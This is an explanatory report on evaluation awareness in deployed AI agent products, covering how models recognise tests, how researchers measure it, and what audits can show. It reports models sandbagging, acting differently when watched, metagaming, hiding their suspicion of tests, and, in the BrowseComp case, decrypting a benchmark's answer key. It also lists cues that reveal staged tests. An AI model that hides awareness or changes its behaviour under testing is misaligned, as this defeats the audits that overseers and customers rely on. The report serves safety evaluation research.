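# Evaluation awareness in deployed agent products: what they inherit from their base models and what audits can show

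## What is an agent product, and what does it mean for it to notice a test?

An AI agent is software in which a language model uses tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, to carry out tasks with limited human involvement. An agent product is an agent that a company offers to customers or the public. Most companies that sell agent products pay for access to a general-purpose model trained by another company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and build the rest themselves.

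Those general-purpose models can often tell a test from real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it worries people who test AI systems because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Most of the research covers models on their own or agents that the model's developer built. Fewer people have studied how far the findings apply to products that one company builds on another company's model.

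### The layers of a product

A language model takes in text and returns text. It can look up an order or send money only when someone connects it to systems that do these things, and an agent product consists largely of such connections. The table shows the product's layers, using the invented example of an online furniture shop that buys a customer-service agent from a software company.

| Layer | What it consists of | Who decides it in the example |
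|---|---|---|
| Base model | The trained general-purpose model | The model's developer |
| Further training (optional) | Extra training on examples from the product's field | The software company |
| Harness | System prompt, tool definitions, memory, permissions, and the loop that runs the model | The software company |
| Customer's configuration | House rules, tone, spending limits, choice of tools | The shop |
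| Live tools and data | Order database, payment system, incoming messages | The shop, its suppliers and its customers |

Suppose a customer writes that a table has arrived with a cracked leg and asks for a refund. The harness places this message inside a longer text that opens with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer never sees. The system prompt includes the shop's rules, such as the requirement that an employee approve refunds above £200. Descriptions of the available tools follow, along with anything the memory holds from earlier conversations. The base model processes all of this and returns a request to look up the order. The harness runs the look-up in the shop's live database, adds the result (one table, bought nine days ago for £340) and calls the model again. The model then returns a request to refund £340. The harness holds the payment because it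 exceeds the limit, and an employee approves it. A third call to the model produces the reply to the customer.

Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only the text that the harness supplies, so any clues about whether the customer is real must be in that text. An order numbered 12345, or a database that returns exactly the fact the test needs, could reveal an audit.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem at the UK government's AI Security Institute, as they describe in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They were using Petri, an open-source tool in which one model tests another by playing the user and the tools. Without close guidance, the testing model invented suspiciously convenient tools and returned results that looked fake. So they intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to Anthropic's servers. They used these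 requests to work out its tools, its pattern of calls and its handling of earlier text, then built an imitation of the harness for their tests.

Products differ a good deal in who controls each layer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with Breeze, a platform from the software company HubSpot on which businesses set up their own agents. OpenAI controls both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, but HubSpot supplies the harness, and the business fills in prompt templates and decides which actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, the business cannot inspect the model, and none of the companies involved sees the whole product.

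The term "base model" has two meanings. In machine-learning research, it usually means a model that has only been pretrained, so it has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. In writing about products, it means the finished model on which a product runs. This report uses the second meaning and calls a model that has only been pretrained a "pretrained checkpoint". Several stages of training lie between the two, and they can affect evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model, on two sets of harmful requests. The rate of outputs mentioning that the model might be in a test was about the same after training on worked examples and after training on preferred answers, but substantially higher after reinforcement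 learning on problems with checkable answers. A result from one stage of training may therefore not hold for the finished model that a company rents.

### What companies disclose about their agents

Staufer and colleagues chose the Index's 30 products from 95 candidates, which they found by putting research queries to language models. A product had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals by making several tool calls on its own, change things in its environment and handle loosely worded instructions. It also had to be publicly available, usable off the shelf and prominent by at least one measure, such as search interest or its developer's market value. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five are browser agents and 13 are platforms for automating business work. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public information, with a cutoff of 31 December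 2025, and ran no tests. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four products.

No newer edition has appeared, and the project's website, the AI Agent Index, still shows this one. Its figures therefore describe the market as it was eleven months ago.

Almost all the products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The exceptions come mainly from Chinese developers, who use their own models. Nine of the 13 business platforms let the customer choose among models from different providers, so two deployments of the same product may not share a base model. The concentration helps researchers somewhat, because a sound result about one Claude model is evidence about every product that runs on it, though only partial evidence. Leon Staufer, who led the work, argued in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures,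 study finds* that behaviour critical to safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model, and that very few developers publish evaluations of these.

Four of the 30 products (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) have an agent-specific system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a system and what it found. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three products (Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) and no information about it for 23. The other four fit neither group. HubSpot, for example, mentions a penetration test (an attempt to break into the system) of Breeze but doesn't give the method or results.

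Every product on those two short lists comes from a company that trains its own models. For products built on another company's model, the Index contains no agent-specific system card and no clearly documented outside safety test. Even Claude Code, the only product with information in all eight safety fields, has an entry that refers to the system card of its base model, Claude Opus 4.5, for safety evaluations.

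Some companies may test thoroughly and publish nothing, so missing documents do not prove that a company ran no tests. The Index also leaves out agents made for a single field, so it would cover the furniture shop's agent only indirectly, if someone had built that agent on a general platform.

### Four things that "noticing" can mean

In a widely reported early case from March 2024, Anthropic was testing whether Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence about pizza toppings in a mass of unrelated documents. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* reproduced the account by Anthropic's Alex Albert, with the caution that the model could have learned about such tests from its training data and that the remark did not prove self-awareness.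 Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it’s in alignment evaluations* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a test in up to 33% of runs of one scenario, in which it took a multiple-choice exam and found a note implying that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. Later in 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic and two outside evaluators found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognising tests.

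These reports do not all describe the same thing. Evaluation awareness here means a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, whether or not it says so or acts on it. Feng and colleagues distinguish between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. It also helps to distinguish between whether a model can recognise a test when asked and whether it does so unprompted.

Suppose an auditor, posing as a customer, asks the shop's agent for a refund on a stranger's order. Afterwards, a researcher shows the base model the conversation and asks whether it was a test. A correct answer shows that the model can recognize the test when asked, but not that it suspected one while handling the refund. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also points out this limit. During the refund, the model may never have computed whether it was being tested. If it did suspect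 a test without being asked, the text may not show it.

When a model mentions in its reasoning or reply that it may be in a test, researchers call this verbalised awareness. Counting such remarks gives a lower bound on how often models notice a test. In another group of Apollo Research's scenarios, models that did not write out their reasoning mentioned a test in 1% of runs or fewer, and Apollo could not tell whether they had failed to notice or had noticed but not said so.

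A model can get better at identifying tests while mentioning them less often. In the imitation of Claude Code that Souly and colleagues built, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases with reasoning switched on, against 36.3% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked to pick out the tests, the newer model did slightly better, by two or three percentage points in some settings. The gap seems to have widened since. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. All of these figures come from Anthropic's models in staged settings, not from third-party products.

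Whether an agent acted on a suspicion is harder to establish than any of this, because the claim is about what it would otherwise have done. If the shop's agent refuses the auditor's refund and its reasoning contains the words "this may be a test", the suspicion may have caused the refusal, or the agent may refuse every such request. To separate the two, someone has to change the suspicion while keeping the request the same, or compare the test with real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results so far, but describes one case where the link is clear. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, Claude Opus 4.6 searched legitimately without success, inferred that it was in an evaluation, identified which one and decrypted the answer key. It did this twice across 1,266 problems and failed in 16 other attempts.

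That case also shows that a model acting on a suspicion that it is being tested may still behave badly. It can misjudge what counts as passing. OpenAI gives the example of a test in which the model ought to refuse dangerous instructions. The model correctly identifies a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) but wrongly concludes that the testers reward obedience. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading and oversight instead of the task. An auditor therefore can't tell from a high recognition rate alone whether the results overstate or understate how well the model behaves.

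### The auditor's problem

An audit samples an agent's behaviour under staged conditions. The auditor of the shop's agent writes some conversations, runs them and counts how often the agent does something it should not. The shop, or its insurer, wants to know how often the agent will do the same thing with real customers. The difference between the two rates is the evaluation-deployment gap.

Collecting more test data does not close the gap between an agent's behaviour in tests and its behaviour in deployment. If the agent never pays a wrongful refund in 1,000 independent staged conversations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of wrongful refunds in conversations of that kind is below about 0.3%. With 10,000 clean conversations the bound falls to 0.03%, but the gap is as uncertain as before. As Feng and colleagues put it, the validity of safety evaluations rests on an implicit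 assumption that behaviour in a test approximates behaviour in deployment.

Evaluation awareness is one way that assumption can fail. O'Brien separates tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do. A model that recognises a capability test may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and so hide a dangerous skill. In a test of its tendencies, it may appear more honest or more cautious than it would be in use. Most of a buyer's questions about a customer-service agent are about tendencies, such as whether it leaks another customer's address or gives in to someone who shouts.

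The assumption can also fail without any awareness, because real customers are angrier, vaguer or more inventive than the auditor's imitations. Some suspicion does no harm to the audit. Souly and colleagues observe that if the tasks in a test match those in deployment, suspicion that comes from the task itself should arise about equally often in both. For example, an agent has as much reason to suspect a test when a real customer tries to claim a refund on a stranger's order as when an auditor does. Suspicion harms the audit when the agent's behaviour depends on cues that appear only in the staged conversations.

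## How do researchers measure whether a model can tell a test from real use?

Researchers can't directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so they measure signs that should accompany that suspicion. They search the model's reasoning for remarks about tests, ask a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, have a judge model pick the real transcript out of a pair, or look for a pattern in the model's internal activations. These methods often give conflicting results, and each needs a different kind of access. The results below concern models on their own or coding agents, and none measures awareness in a third-party product.

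### Reading the model's reasoning

The simplest method is to run the test scenarios, give each transcript to a judge model, and report how often the judge finds a remark about being tested. This is the rate of verbalised awareness that developers usually publish in system cards.

The measured rate of evaluation awareness depends on the judge's instructions. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, adapted a judge prompt from Apollo Research that excludes reactions to facts inside the scenario. If a scenario warns that models scoring above 50% won't be deployed, and the model considers scoring lower, the judge should not count that as awareness, but it should count a remark that the whole situation looks artificial. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its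 strategy), with instructions to choose the lower grade when in doubt. On MASK, a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of the answers from each of six open models scored 0. A less strict judge might have found more awareness, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

A single rate can also mix remarks that the input is a test question with remarks that someone means to evaluate the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* separated the two for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model noted in 34.5% of cases that it was looking at a test question, but never that someone meant to evaluate it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 14.0% of outputs mentioned an intention to evaluate and 0.5% mentioned a test question. An auditor who stages a refund fraud would care mainly about remarks that mention an intention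 to evaluate.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test. Such remarks became less common from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, even though recognition when asked rose. Accounts differ on the size of that rise. O'Brien reports eight percentage points, while *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports an increase from 12.5% to 45.5%. The two sets of figures may measure different things, such as overall accuracy and the share of tests correctly identified. A recognition rate is hard to interpret without knowing the question, the transcripts and the scoring method.

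### Asking a model to sort transcripts

The second approach skips the problem of silence by asking a model outright whether a finished transcript came from a test.

Much of the current method dates from early 2025. The interim report *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* compared 162 ways of asking a model whether it was seeing a test or real use, and found that none worked best for every model. It tried them on 198 prompts and transcripts that its three authors had rated for realism. The answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with the human ratings at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent transcripts. Multiple-choice options, placeholder file names and a folder called "testbed" made a transcript look like a test, while typing errors made it look real.

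That project appears to have grown into *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), the first systematic measurement of this ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine models, and that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) puts the human AUROC on the same task at about 0.92. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

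EvalDetectBench keeps the basic idea but revises the method. Li and colleagues assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from 29 benchmarks (98 agentic, 315 chat) and 333 from real use (145 agentic, 188 chat). Most of the real agent transcripts are coding sessions that developers had published, and the real chats come largely from public datasets. The labels are imperfect because the "real use" set includes 20 of Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, which people wrote to provoke bad answers and which a judge could reasonably call tests.

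The judge model reads a transcript followed by a question, such as whether someone will use the output or score it, and gives one of two answers. Li and colleagues code "evaluation" as 1 and "deployment" as 0, repeat this with K different questions and take the average:

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

If the judge answers "evaluation" to four of five questions, the transcript scores 0.8. Comparing these scores across the test and real transcripts gives the judge's AUROC.

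Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each judge. They started with 20 questions, some new and some taken from earlier work, and set aside a fifth of the transcripts for calibration. They tried every combination of up to five questions on that fifth (21,699 combinations) and kept the best. With so many combinations and so few transcripts, some could score well by chance, so they also checked the chosen sets on transcripts outside the calibration sample. On those transcripts, the chosen sets generally matched or beat Needham and colleagues' fixed set once they had three or four questions. The gain ranged from zero to 0.08 AUROC and was zero for three of the six judges in the main comparison.

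Across 12 judges, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families. Google's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83, while the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest judges date from March 2026, so current models do better if the trend has continued.

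The results behind the average vary widely by question and by model. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two work-like benchmarks, SWE-bench and GDPval, it almost always answered that someone wanted a practical task done (a score of 0.00 to 0.05). When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually answered that they came from a benchmark (above 0.89). One GDPval task asked for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and warned that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the warning as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 classed the task as practical because real workflows also include review.

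Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unasked. This holds only if the question does not distort the answers and the model answers honestly. AUROC corrects for part of the distortion because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, and the ranking stays the same if the word "evaluation" in the question raises every score equally. It does not correct for a question that makes ambiguous real conversations look more suspicious but leaves obvious tests unchanged. Nobody has tested the honesty assumption, and if a model concealed its ability, the supposed upper bound would be an underestimate.

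The judge also sees the whole conversation, including the point where the trap becomes apparent, while the shop's agent has to decide on the refund before it has seen how the conversation ends.

### When the writing style gives the answer

Transcripts from real use contain model-written replies, and public collections mix replies from many models. Li and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on which model wrote the replies. They had each of six models judge about 50 real coding-agent sessions from every model in the group, including itself.

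Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use. Those sessions had an average P(eval) of 0.41, against 0.53 for sessions by GPT models and 0.60 for sessions by Gemini models, although all of them were real. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, whereas in a neutral collection it would account for none. Judges gave their own family's sessions only slightly lower scores than other sessions (0.498 against 0.521), so self-recognition does not explain the pattern.

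The cause could have been the users, since people may bring different tasks to different agents. To find out, Li and colleagues cut each conversation down to the user's first message and compared two versions, one with the original model's reply and one with a reply the judge had written. The GPT models' original replies raised P(eval) by about 0.31, and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.08. With the judge's replies in place of the originals, Opus 4.5's tasks looked the most like tests, which its own style had hidden.

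This can give an auditor a false result. If the shop's agent runs on a GPT model and the auditor compares staged conversations with public Claude sessions, a judge may tell the two apart by prose style alone, and the auditor will conclude that the scenarios look fake.

The cleanest remedy is to use real transcripts from the judge's own model family. Regenerating the end of each conversation with the judge does not remove the effect. Even after Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages, the original author still explained 9.9% of the variance. When same-family transcripts are scarce, they propose a statistical correction:

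1. Group the real transcripts by the family of the model that wrote them and by type (chat or agentic).
2. Express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below its group's average.
3. Convert that number to the scale of transcripts from the judge's own family.
4. Mix the result with the original score, at 10% to 90%.

For example, a Claude judge might score a GPT-written coding session 0.60. If such sessions average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, this one is half a standard deviation above average. If Claude-written sessions average 0.40 with the same standard deviation, the equivalent score among them is 0.50. The corrected score is then 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59.

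This small correction adds 0.03 to 0.07 to AUROC and brings the results close to those from same-family transcripts. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 is from before the correction. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties. Five yes-or-no answers allow only six possible scores, so many test and real transcripts score the same, and an adjustment of 0.01 is enough to decide which ranks higher. Li and colleagues present the method as a pragmatic fix with no known error bounds.

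### Picking the real transcript out of a pair

Kissane and colleagues, working with Anthropic, wanted to measure how realistic Petri's staged coding sessions were and to detect small improvements. They built on earlier work by Souly and colleagues and used the realism win rate.

Suppose the auditor of the furniture shop has one staged refund conversation and ten real ones. The auditor shows a judge model the staged conversation paired with each real one in turn. The judge is told that one of the two is a test and the other is real, and it ranks them by realism. If it ranks the staged conversation as more realistic in two of the ten pairs, that conversation's win rate is 20%. If a second staged conversation wins four of its pairs, its rate is 40%, and the audit's average is 30%. The target is about 50%, the rate expected if the judge could not tell staged conversations from real ones and had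 to guess. With only ten real conversations, one changed verdict moves a staged conversation's win rate by ten percentage points.

An alternative is to ask the judge to rate each transcript from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). Kissane and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the ratings clustered around a few values. The model also sometimes confidently labelled real work in Claude Code as a test. A low rating for a staged session could therefore reflect the judge's general tendency to label transcripts as tests instead of a flaw in the staging. In a paired comparison, that tendency affects both transcripts, and the verdict depends on the difference between them.

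The researchers checked the win rate against the ratings and the rate of verbalised awareness. All three improved when Petri received real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The win rate also varied more smoothly from one transcript to the next. The researchers still advise using several measures together.

The result depends on the real transcripts used for comparison. One set was 25 of Kissane's own Claude Code sessions, which were ordinary, low-stakes work, so a judge could do well by calling the more harmful conversation the test. A second set of 30 therefore added conversations in which people made harmful requests or were in a vulnerable situation, taken from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use. Kissane and colleagues also tried hiding one staged transcript among many real ones, but the judge tended to pick the one that differed from the rest, for example in length.

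Results also depend on which model acts as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 differed greatly in how well they spotted the same audits. Kissane and colleagues found no notable difference when they changed the model under test, which seems to conflict with the effect of writing style in EvalDetectBench. But they checked this on only one scenario with ten audits per model, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect.

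A win rate measures how easily one particular judge can pick out an audit's staged conversation when it is shown next to a real one. The agent never gets to make that comparison, so the win rate is weak evidence about the agent.

### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of one). A linear probe is a simple formula used to check the activations for a particular piece of information, in this case whether the text belongs to a test. Using a probe requires white-box access, but the model does not have to generate any text.

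*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probes from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the "evaluator" list from the "real user" list, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the average to length 1. In symbols, for one layer:

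v = (1/16) × Σ [a(realᵢ) − a(testᵢ)], and the direction is d = v / ‖v‖

A new prompt's score is a(prompt) · d, which measures how far its activations point in the direction d. A high score means the prompt looks like real use.

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two pairs of lists with two numbers each. The first pair has (5, 3) for the real user and (1, 1) for the evaluator, and the second has (4, 7) and (2, 1). Subtracting the evaluator's numbers from the real user's gives (4, 2) and (2, 6), which average to (3, 4). Dividing by the length of that average, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt with activations (6, 5) scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6. One with activations (2, 1) scores 2.0, so it looks more like a test.

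In all six open models, the probe separated MASK questions from WildChat prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, though at some other layers it did worse than chance. Adding the probe's direction to a model's activations could also make the model write more about being tested, which suggests that the direction is related to that idea. But across individual prompts, the probe's score correlated only weakly with what the models wrote. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six a randomly chosen direction did as well or better.

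Devbunova shows that a probe may be detecting a prompt's format instead. Benchmark questions usually have a rigid format and real users usually write loosely, so a probe trained on the two can tell them apart by format alone. She trained probes in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had another model rewrite real users' prompts as benchmark-style questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test question written as ordinary conversation. Rewriting real prompts in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

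When Devbunova trained the probe on both formats in both contexts, the error on rewritten real prompts fell to 7.2%. This probe may still detect something narrower than whether a prompt is a test, because all its conversational "tests" came from one dialogue dataset. Both probes also labelled every prompt in two well-known sets of harmful requests as real use.

Researchers have nothing to check a probe against, because nobody knows, for any given prompt, whether the model suspected a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tried to create the missing labels by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to their answers when they believe they are being evaluated. Further training suppressed talk of tests in the model's reasoning but kept the sign. On benchmark-style questions,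 the sign worked roughly as intended, appearing in fewer than 1% of answers when the system prompt stated that there was no evaluation.

They then tried to predict the sign from activations, using tools built on the original model. The best of ten linear probes reached a median AUROC of 0.66 across four datasets. Probes built from contrasting prompts, as in the example above, got 0.45 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. Two newer techniques, the Jacobian Lens (which translates activations into likely words) and Activation Oracles (models that answer questions about activations), reached 0.72 and 0.63. These results come from one artificially trained model that rarely produced the sign in agentic tasks, but the setting was meant to be easy. If a probe on an agent's base model detects no suspicion of a test, that is weak evidence that the agent had none.

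### Why false alarms matter

Most published figures measure how often models recognise tests. An auditor also needs to know how often the same model mistakes real customers for testers, because the evaluation-deployment gap depends on the difference between the two rates.

Suppose the shop's agent never pays a wrongful refund when it suspects a test, and pays one in 10% of fraudulent requests that it takes to be real. It suspects a test in 90% of the auditor's conversations, so the audit finds wrongful refunds in 1% of them. If it also suspects a test in 85% of real fraud attempts, the true rate is 1.5%, and the audit was nearly right. If it suspects a test in only 2% of real attempts, the true rate is 9.8%. Detection in tests is 90% both times. On these assumptions the gap is

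10% × (detection rate in tests − false-alarm rate in real use)

which gives 0.5 percentage points in one case and 8.8 in the other. From the audit alone, the two agents look identical.

Models sometimes mistake real use for a test, mostly when a conversation is unusual or harmful. Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of transcripts that both came from real use. It tended to pick harmful WildChat conversations as the test and judged Claude Code sessions the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. When Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered harmful WildChat requests themselves, they mentioned a test about 1% of the time. The rate was much higher for Qwen3.5-27B. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that the model's outputs mentioned an intention to evaluate on 9.5% of WildChat prompts, compared with 7.5% on StrongREJECT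 and 0.5% on AgentHarm, which are actual safety tests. Some of the WildChat users may have been testing the chatbot, so some of these mentions may have been correct.

The wording of the question also changes the rate. In a comment on *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, a reader with access to Anthropic's internal Claude Code traffic described asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether each of 100 random prompts served a user or a test. The model answered "real" all three times for 94 of them, and the other six may have been actual tests. A wording that presented the questioner as an auditor looking for fake conversations produced many more false alarms on ordinary use.

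For a customer-service agent, the false-alarm rate that matters is the rate on customer conversations that resemble those in the audit. Most customers only want to know when a delivery will arrive, so an average over all customers would hide that rate.

### What an auditor can measure from outside

An auditor who has only the product's interface can type messages, read replies and sometimes see what the agent did, so they can't use some measures, and the rest are weaker.

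| Measure | What it needs | What the interface alone allows |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised awareness | The agent's full reasoning | Counting remarks in visible replies |
| Recognition when asked | Transcripts, a judge model and real conversations for comparison | Judging the visible part of staged conversations against public ones |
| Realism win rate | Real conversations from the product | A rough comparison with public conversations |
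| Linear probes | Activations | Nothing |

Visible replies usually contain almost no remarks about being tested, as Apollo Research found with models that did not write out their reasoning, so a low count does not show that a model is unaware of the test. Hidden reasoning is also where a model's guess about the purpose of a test would appear. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that this guess matters for behaviour separately from whether the model recognises a test, and none of the four scores records it.

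Sorting transcripts is the most practical option. It requires only paid access to a judge model, and Li and colleagues put the cost of repeating their main experiments at $2,627. The best judge would be the product's own base model, if the auditor can identify it. But the judge receives only the visible conversation, whereas the agent also receives the system prompt, the tool definitions and the raw results of each look-up. If those contain an obvious sign of a test environment, such as an empty customer database, the auditor's score won't reflect it.

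The auditor could also ask the agent itself the question. This keeps the hidden context in place, but the harness may block questions unrelated to furniture, and a product with memory may carry the question into later conversations. It is safer to ask at the end of a conversation, from an account the auditor will not use again.

Public transcripts can partly substitute for a product's own conversations as examples of real use. Williams (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found public chats informative enough to help forecast how often a model misbehaves in production. But the public transcripts in these studies are mostly general chat and coding, written by a mixture of models, so an auditor who compares refund conversations with them may end up measuring differences in topic or prose style. A few dozen real conversations from the shop, with personal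 details removed, would work better. They would also let the auditor estimate the false-alarm rate, which requires real conversations.

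## Does a product inherit this sensitivity from its base model?

A product that calls an unchanged model through the developer's interface has all of the base model's ability to recognise tests, because it runs on the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Other products use a model that has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the product maker's own examples, or distilled, meaning trained on text written by another, usually larger model. Both kinds probably keep much of the original model's ability, but the evidence comes from models studied outside products. No published study appears to have compared one model's evaluation awareness across several products.

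### Calling an unchanged model

If the furniture shop's agent calls a Claude model, researchers have already tested the model that handles its refunds. Inside the product, that model can still recognise anything it can recognise when asked. How often it suspects a test depends partly on the text the harness supplies.

A single line in the system prompt can change how often a model signals that it believes it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tested a Qwen model trained to add the sign § when it holds this belief, with and without a system prompt line stating that the interaction was an evaluation. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the line raised the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 94%. On real conversations from WildChat, the share rose from 15% to 62%. The line had little effect in two agentic tests, where the share rose from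 zero to 6% on AgentHarm and stayed below 1% on Agentic Misalignment. Perhaps one line has less effect among tool definitions and look-up results, or perhaps the model never properly learned to use the sign in agentic tasks.

A product's system prompt can contain leftovers from development, such as a "staging" label, that may make the model suspect a test. If the auditor tests the live product, the label appears in both staged and real conversations, so it widens the evaluation-deployment gap only if it raises suspicion more in the staged ones. A harness can also lower suspicion, because the shop's actual rules and a database of real orders make a staged complaint look more ordinary. A harness that hides the model's reasoning makes awareness harder to detect but doesn't reduce it.

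The best evidence on how much a harness matters comes from coding. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 programming tasks. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most eight percentage points between harnesses, and most of those differences could have been chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same for both models: Goose runs failed mainly through faulty reasoning, OpenHands runs through poor checking or running out of turns, and OpenCode runs by idling until time ran out.

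Vats and Golev did not measure evaluation awareness, and their harnesses were not commercial products. But if a harness can determine how a model fails, it could plausibly also affect how often the model suspects a test. A rate of suspicion measured on the model alone is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in a product.

Products seem to inherit some of this sensitivity from their base models. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes how Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reasoned about a grader that did not exist, whether or not the prompt mentioned one. OpenAI found the same behavior, metagaming, in its own products. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. In staged tests, the released version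 of o3 showed metagaming in 58.3% of runs of one impossible coding task. These figures cover different models and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that ordinary work rarely brings out the behavior.

A claim that a product uses an unchanged base model needs checking, because companies can run the same weights in different ways. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two set-ups of Kimi K3, one hosted by its developer with reasoning on and a content filter active, and the other hosted by another company with reasoning off and no filter. A product maker could use a set-up similar to either one. The comparison can show that the set-ups differ but not why, since the host, the reasoning and the filter all changed together.

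### Products built on open-weight models

A product maker that wants full control over further training needs the base model's weights, which it can download if the model is open-weight. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Until recently these models showed little evaluation awareness, which may have made them look easier to audit.

Neo Research, a safety-testing lab in Singapore, found in June 2026 that this had changed. It tested models from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI on fictional scenarios, originally from Anthropic, that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that awareness among the Chinese models had risen within a few months from near zero to close to the American level. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gave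 awareness scores of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, against nearly 80% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Both headlines claim more than these numbers support, because the numbers measure how often a model showed awareness, not how often it changed its behaviour. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the notice for a talk by the lab's founder, Clement Neo, makes the narrower claim that Kimi K2.6 showed awareness in 60% of test instances. The scenarios are also well known, so a model's training data may have included descriptions of them. For a product maker, the spread between models matters more than any single score, because two open-weight models with similar prices and coding ability may differ severalfold in how often they notice a staged scenario.

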